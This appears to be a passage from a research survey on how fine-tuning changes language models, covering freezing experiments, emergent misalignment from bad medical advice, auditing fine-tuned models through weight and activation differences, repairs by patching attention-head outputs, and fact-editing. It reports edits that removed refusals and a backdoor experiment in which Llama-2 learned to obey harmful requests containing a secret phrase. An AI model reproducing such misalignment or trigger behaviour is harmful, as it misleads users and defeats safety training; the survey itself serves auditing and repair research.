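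The researchers also fine-tuned the unedited models as a control. The average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%, but four of the five models were already above 95% and had little room to rise. In the fifth, the rate rose from 60% to 79%. At least in that model, some of the recovery may have come from fine-tuning that increases refusals whether or not the model has been edited.

Refusal didn't always come back. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a scoring model prefers, the average refusal rate was still only 7%. Another edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after ordinary fine-tuning on data with few examples that opposed it. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit loses its effect when training opposes it, but they didn't vary how strongly training opposed an edit within one set-up.

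Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, likewise found that freezing the layers where they had located refusal did not reliably preserve it.

### Different parts can learn the same behaviour

Rerouting is possible only if more than one part of the model can learn the behaviour. Emergent misalignment seems to meet this condition. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, on insecure code using a LoRA adapter in just one layer. Misalignment was strong with the adapter in layer 21 or 41, moderate in layer 31 and almost absent in layer 51. All the adapters also made the answers less coherent, which makes misalignment harder to score, but manual checks confirmed that some answers were misaligned.

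Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, give more direct evidence from small transformers with two layers of attention. In each sequence, the model saw two pictures with random labels, then one of the pictures again, and had to give its label. After ordinary training, several of the eight heads in the second layer worked as induction heads. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together.

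Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights, once for each second-layer head, with all the other second-layer heads switched off throughout. They did this by clamping, which fixes chosen activations at set values during training. Every head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than the full set. So the network didn't need any particular second-layer head, or more than one of them, but having several sped up learning.

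Clamping is a stricter test than freezing because a frozen head can still contribute to the behaviour. The clamped heads contributed nothing, so the remaining head must have produced the behaviour.

The order in which the heads learned also depended on which others were present. When each head learned alone, the strongest head in the full network was the fastest, but the second strongest was among the slowest. Which head learns a function in ordinary training therefore does not reliably show which heads could have learned it.

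Much larger models can also learn when only one part is trained. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, studied models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The main one, π0.5, has 18 transformer blocks that process images and language and 18 that generate actions. The researchers trained one block at a time and froze the rest, so training could change about 1% of the weights that full fine-tuning would.

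On five simulated tasks, where the model initially succeeded 40–60% of the time, training a single late action block worked about as well as training all the blocks. Several neighbouring blocks gave similar results. On three tasks with a real robot arm, both versions succeeded in all 30 attempts at each task, while the starting models had succeeded 53% of the time on average.

The training method also used two small helper networks, one to adjust the robot's actions and one to score them. These might have accounted for the improvement, so Jia and colleagues also tested the robot model without them. It had improved substantially on all five simulated tasks.

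The choice of which block to train mattered less among the action blocks than among the image and language blocks. On one task, the final success rate ranged from 88% to 95% depending on which action block was trained, and from 49% to 93% depending on which image or language block was trained. Within one action block, training only the attention, only the MLP or only the normalisation weights worked nearly as well as training the whole block.

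The frozen blocks were still in use and were responding to different inputs, so the trained block had not taken over from them. Attention in later, frozen blocks shifted towards the robot's actions and away from the written instruction, much as it did in full fine-tuning.

### When freezing does limit learning

Two studies from 2026 report that freezing parts of a model during training can prevent it from learning some things, which would mean that training can't always make up for frozen parts by changing others. One study has much stronger results than the other.

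Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, divided the 28 layers of a vision-language model into early, middle and late thirds, and froze one third at a time during 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Their vision score counts questions the model answers correctly only when it can see the image. The alignment score counts questions it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description, and the reasoning score comes from mathematics problems without images.

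| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

When the late layers were frozen during reinforcement learning, the model still made the entire gain in reasoning and six of the eight points gained in alignment. Its vision score fell, but ordinary training hadn't improved vision either. The paper's conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains from reinforcement learning is therefore too strong.

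The average score on three standard benchmarks was 34.0 before reinforcement learning, 33.3 after ordinary training and 33.2 after training with the late layers frozen, so there was little gain for freezing to eliminate. The researchers don't report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

Copying layers between models gives better evidence that the late layers can produce some of the improvement. In three model families, copying the middle and late layers from the version trained with reinforcement learning into the version from before that training raised alignment by 3 to 5 points and reasoning by 1 to 4. This shows what those layers contribute after ordinary training, but doesn't test whether training could have improved the model as much without changing them.

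The middle layers also had the largest weight updates in ordinary training. Yet freezing them preserved the gain in alignment and produced the highest reasoning score in the table, though it somewhat reduced vision performance.

The evidence on factual learning is much clearer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't. They trained different groups of weights and froze the rest. The last column gives accuracy on previously learned facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

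| Trained weights | New facts | Known facts in training | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of attention matrix | 0.5–0.6% | 91–94% | 90–93% |
| All attention matrices | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP output matrices | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP input matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All MLP matrices | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training any one type of attention matrix alone taught the model how to answer the questions, but almost none of the new facts. Training only the MLP blocks worked about as well as training everything. The model learned 94% of the new facts when both the input and output matrices of those blocks could change, but only 24% when just the input matrices could change and 9% when just the output matrices could.

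These results agree with the Guarded Freezing experiment, in which a model learned new facts almost perfectly with attention frozen. They don't prove that attention can't store facts. The MLP blocks in this model contain several times as many weights as attention, so attention may have had too few weights to store the new facts. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention matrices made the models forget older facts. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were also learning new ones. Only limiting training to a single type of attention matrix prevented the forgetting.

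Freezing the MLP blocks did much less harm when the model had to learn a general way of responding. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and had another model compare its answers with reference answers. The rate at which the fine-tuned model's answers were preferred rose from 38.8% before training to 50.5% when all weights were trainable and to 47.2% when only attention was. Scores for the same model varied by one or two points between evaluations, so training only attention clearly kept most of the gain.

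### Why the results differ

The main cases differ in which parts the researchers froze, how much could still change, how long training lasted and how strongly the data favoured the behaviour.

| Study | Fixed or blocked | Free to change | Training | Was the behaviour learned or regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 20 features at layer 20 | LoRA adapters | All examples give bad advice; up to several passes | Much reduced after one pass, then returned |
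| Glass and colleagues | Nothing frozen; the edit stayed almost intact | All weights | About 0.1% of examples refuse; 1,024 steps | Mostly |
| Singh and colleagues | Seven of eight second-layer heads | One second-layer head and the first layer | Every example requires the behaviour; until learned | Yes, but later |
| Jia and colleagues | All but one block | About 1% of weights | Practice guided by rewards | Yes |
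| Li and colleagues | Late third of layers | The other layers | Rewards for correct answers; 2,000 steps | Mostly |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Everything except attention | Attention | Half the examples contain new facts; repeated passes | Almost no new facts |

The number of trainable weights explains little about how well a model learns. Training one block was enough for the robot model, but the language model learned only a quarter of the new facts with all of its MLP input matrices trainable, even though these are a far larger share of its weights than the one block is of the robot model's.

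The abilities a model had before training may matter more. The robot model succeeded about half the time at the start, and the models in the refusal study had refused almost every harmful request before the edit. A small change somewhere may be enough to make a model use an ability it already has, but training has to store an unfamiliar fact, and that may require particular weights. Glass and colleagues suggest that existing circuits might explain the return of refusals, but none of these studies tests the idea directly.

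A short experiment can make a part look essential when the part only speeds up learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked features during training, which held back misalignment for one pass through the data but not for longer. The single heads that Singh and colleagues trained needed extra time to learn.

The effect of freezing a part can also depend on how often the training data requires the behaviour. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes further training of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with a passage repeatedly inserted for it to memorise. When the passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model couldn't memorise it by changing only its MLP blocks or only its attention heads. When the passage appeared once in every 10,000, the model with frozen attention heads memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights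 could change.

The researchers conclude that memorisation requires changes to the MLP blocks, while the model can largely reuse the attention it already has. But the MLP blocks held 35% of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17%, so the difference may partly reflect how many weights were left to train. The effect of frequency is easier to interpret because the same weights were frozen at both frequencies. With attention frozen, the model failed at the lower frequency and mostly succeeded at the higher one.

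## What can a comparison of weights tell someone who audits or edits a model?

A developer who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning may want to know how its behaviour changed and which parts to inspect or repair. Subtracting one set of weights from the other takes little compute and doesn't require the training data. But many different parts can learn the same behaviour, and a part can behave differently even if its own weights didn't change, so the parts that changed most may not be the ones the developer needs to inspect or repair.

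### Repairing a model with outputs from the original

In August 2026, a researcher used the difference in weights as the first step in repairing a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had been fine-tuned with LoRA on bad medical advice. The method adapts the function-vector experiments described earlier, but copies outputs between two models instead of between two prompts.

The search covered 1,008 units, made up of 784 attention heads (28 in each of 28 layers) and 224 slices of the MLP blocks (2,368 neurons each).

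1. Rank the units by how much the adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each unit's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Measure how far this shifts the model towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions, and keep the units that clearly stand out.
3. Repeat the measurement on easy science questions, to catch units whose replacement damages the model in general.
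4. Add the remaining units one at a time. Keep each one only if the whole set improves on medicine and the science score stays above a limit.

The search ended with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. The researcher then tested several repairs on 36 new medical questions. Another language model rated the answers, which were not labeled with the version that produced them.

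| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads' outputs from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one direction removed from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

By the researcher's account, the adapter was in the output matrices of the MLP blocks, so training had not changed the weights of the repairing heads. Across units, the rank correlation between adapter change and effect on behaviour was −0.167. The heads could still carry the bad advice, because changes in the MLP blocks alter what later heads receive. Reverting the weights of an unchanged head would do nothing, whereas replacing its output removes the effect of its altered input. The experiment therefore shows that the bad advice depends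 on what these heads now output.

The first step is hard to reconcile with this account. If the adapter changed only MLP weights, all 784 heads would tie at zero, and the ranking would give no reason to shortlist any of them. Either the adapter also changed attention weights, or some heads were shortlisted while tied at zero. The researcher also never tested the 808 units outside the shortlist, some of which may have been better.

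Random sets of 17 units affected the medical multiple-choice score much less than the chosen heads did (1.5 points against 8.0). But the chosen heads also raised the science score by 4.3 points, and the random sets raised it by only 0.2, so part of the effect may not be specific to medicine. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search at first found almost nothing, because the limit on the science score suited only Qwen. With a looser limit, it found 14 units, which raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

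The researcher treats the figures as worked examples rather than precise measurements. They come from one random seed and only from LoRA models, and no clinician checked the answers. The repair also needs both models in memory, because the researcher has not built it into the weights.

Multiple-choice scores could also mislead. When the researcher added the average difference in activations between the two models to the original Qwen, its multiple-choice margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2, which suggested that the bad behaviour had appeared. But 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction of the same size and 14 with no change.

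Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a better-controlled test of the same kind of repair. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, with adapters in both the attention and MLP blocks. They ranked attention heads by their effect on activations rather than by the size of their weight changes. To measure this effect, they copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and recorded how far the activations at layer 23 moved along a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

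They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs, and did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
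| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the financial and sports results are too large to be explained by replacing arbitrary heads. In the medical model, more than half the misalignment remained. Copying the five heads into the original model moved its activations about a fifth of the way to the medical model's and about half the way to the other two models'. Haseeb and Tahir measured this movement along one direction, so the result doesn't show that the heads alone can produce misaligned answers.

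### Reading the training topic from activations

An auditor who doesn't know what a model learned in fine-tuning can sometimes find out by comparing its activations with the original model's on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between each fine-tuned model and its original. They then translated these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text.

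For a model trained on false documents about baking, the words included "Culinary". A language-model agent that saw such results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad training topic in 91% of cases. Without the results, the best agent identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

These traces don't identify the parts that the new behaviour needs. A difference at the middle layer could come from any earlier head or MLP block. Averaging over unrelated texts also keeps what the model always adds, such as a general leaning towards baking, but loses what it does only in response to relevant questions. In early experiments, Minder and colleagues added the difference to an original model. The model then wrote scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts.

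They did test whether the models use the trace. At the middle layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's, leaving all other directions unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, so the trace helped them predict those documents. On unrelated text the loss fell in two of the three, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. The test covered one direction in the activations, not any head or layer.

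A missing trace is not reassuring either. The agents failed when the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

### Layers that change the representation most

Some evidence favours choosing layers by how much the representation changes in them. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured how similar each layer's representation of a set of inputs was to those of neighbouring layers. Low similarity means the representation changes sharply at that point in the network. They measured this before fine-tuning, so it reflects the change from one layer to the next, not the change that training causes.

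They then fine-tuned five models on five datasets and reverted each layer, together with its neighbours, to its earlier weights. The lower a layer's similarity had been, the more the reversion tended to raise the loss, with rank correlations from −0.51 to −0.97. The measurement therefore predicted fairly well which updates a fine-tuned model would need, although the groups of layers overlapped and so provide less evidence than the same number of separate groups would. In a version of Llama 2 without chat training, the correlation was weak or absent.

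When Liu and colleagues trained only five layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss fell faster with the five lowest-similarity layers than with the five highest. They also fine-tuned the model on data that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a secret phrase. Afterwards it gave fully harmful answers 35.0% of the time if no layers had been frozen, 17.7% if the five highest-similarity layers had been, and 9.0% if the five lowest had been. Freezing the highest-similarity layers, which were supposedly unimportant, still halved the rate. The study didn't compare either group with random layers or with the layers whose weights moved furthest, so it supports selecting layers by similarity, which is a different measure of change from how far the weights moved.

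### Predicting what the model will need after training

Someone who wants to train only the important parts of a model has to choose them before training, but the important parts can shift as the model learns. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues located 800 weight matrices that Mistral-7B used for arithmetic and trained only those. This had no substantial advantage over training 800 random matrices split the same way between attention and MLP blocks. Matrices located in a model that had already been fine-tuned worked much better, but finding them that way means fine-tuning the model twice.

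Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later result from a very short trial run, which uses 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate. Let $\Delta$ be the small update from this run, $E$ the estimated effect of one weight or matrix on the task, and $S$ the gradient of $E$ with respect to the model's weights. The prediction is

$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + K\Delta)\big]\cdot K\Delta,$$

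where $K$ says how many times further full training will go in the same direction. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the estimated end. If a weight's effect starts at 1 and grows by 0.02 per trial-sized step at first and 0.01 at the end, then with $K = 100$ the prediction is $1 + 0.015 \times 100 = 2.5$. This weight would overtake one whose effect starts at 2 and stays there. Since nobody knows the right $K$, the method averages over ten values from a range that depends on the task.

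One version trains only the top 20% of individual weights, which the paper calls neurons. The other gives more important matrices larger LoRA adapters. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic.

| How the parts were chosen | Individual weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| At random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| By effect in the original model | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| By effect after the trial run | 87.2% | 99.6% |
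| By predicted effect | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The very low score for training every weight is suspicious, since freezing weights can't make a better solution available. The training settings were probably wrong for full fine-tuning. The comparison with random selection is fairer because it keeps training capacity the same. Most of the improvement over the original model's ranking came from the trial run, though the full prediction helped more as the arithmetic got harder.

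The prediction multiplies movement, $\Delta$, by a measure of sensitivity. The experiments mainly cover tasks with very short answers, often a single token. They show which weights are useful to train, which may differ from the weights the finished model needs.

### Where to edit a fact

Developers who want to correct a single fact also have to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that an edit works best in the layer where the model stores the fact. They located each fact with causal tracing, the noise-based patching described earlier. This method scores a layer by restoring the original MLP outputs there and in neighbouring layers, then measuring how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

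At layer 6 of GPT-J, the default layer for ROME, the correlation between tracing scores and how well edits worked was slightly negative (−0.13). If the assumption were right, it would have been positive, because facts with a high score at that layer would be easier to overwrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, tracing scores alone explained 1.6% of the variation in how well edits worked.

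There was little variation to explain, since ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained a large share of that variation, probably mainly because edits failed at the last layer. But the researchers also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals that left more room for results to differ.

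The mismatch may arise because tracing restores a true answer while editing inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model answered when the subject was noisy. In a fourth variant, which closely resembles tracing, they trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise. They found a clear positive link only in this variant, and even there tracing explained just 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. In every case, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

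Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. On this view, tracing can correctly identify where a fact travels through the model and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. The study covered short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

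Later work mostly agrees. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up experiments with the same outcome and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that tracing may not even give a stable location, since it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an exception among models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits also worked well at many layers with low scores.

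The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because their activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads worked far better than adding it to random heads. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to tuning all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the simple edit suited them, so it didn't show that truthfulness was located only there.

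### Fine-tuning a single number

A 2026 experiment tried a much more restricted kind of edit. It used the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and his co-authors had split into simple subcomponents. Instead of adding new matrices, as LoRA does, the researcher allowed training only to rescale existing subcomponents:

$$W(m) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top,$$

where each $m_c$ starts at 1 and only a few chosen ones can change. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text without harming its English.

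The researcher began by rescaling 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. This suppressed German but also damaged French, Spanish and Italian, which the training objective did not protect. The damage occurred because 13 of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general and only one to German alone, according to their automatically generated labels. Rescaling only that one, which meant training a single number, worked better. With as few as four German tokens of training data, it reduced the model's performance in German to the level of guessing and did almost no harm to English. LoRA needed 32 tokens for the same result.

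The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. It barely affected French and Spanish but still damaged Italian, apparently because the label was not entirely accurate. A LoRA adapter restricted to the same matrix damaged all three languages, so finding the right matrix was not enough to make the edit precise.

The comparison of training data makes the single number look better than it should, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German text. The method also can't teach the model anything new, because it only strengthens, weakens or reverses what is already there. But it has a practical advantage for an auditor, because the developer could read the labels, see which subcomponents were too general, and remove them from the edit.

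### A workable order of tests

These results suggest using the comparison of weights to decide what to test first, and then relying on interventions.

1. **Nominate parts by movement.** Check that the two models really are parent and child, and rank components by both absolute and relative change. Add components that a gradient estimate marks as influential, plus a random sample, to catch parts whose own weights barely changed.
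2. **Patch or revert them.** Revert parts whose weights changed, and patch in the original model's outputs for parts whose weights didn't. Compare the result with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and check unrelated abilities. Judge the behaviour itself, such as written answers, and test parts in groups as well as singly, in case one makes up for another.
3. **Keep only the nominated updates.** Add them to the original model and see whether the behaviour appears. If the parts are heads whose weights didn't change, copy their outputs from the fine-tuned model instead.
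4. **Train the repaired model further.** Use both ordinary data and data that favours the old behaviour. Measure the behaviour as well as the edited weights, since refusals returned in the study by Glass and colleagues while the edit stayed almost intact.

For the medical model, the researcher completed only the first two steps. The third would be to copy the outputs of the 17 heads from the fine-tuned model into the original and see whether the original starts giving bad advice. The fourth would be to build the repair into the weights and resume training. A developer who only wants a safer model could skip the third step but not the fourth. Someone who claims to have found the source of the bad advice also needs the third.
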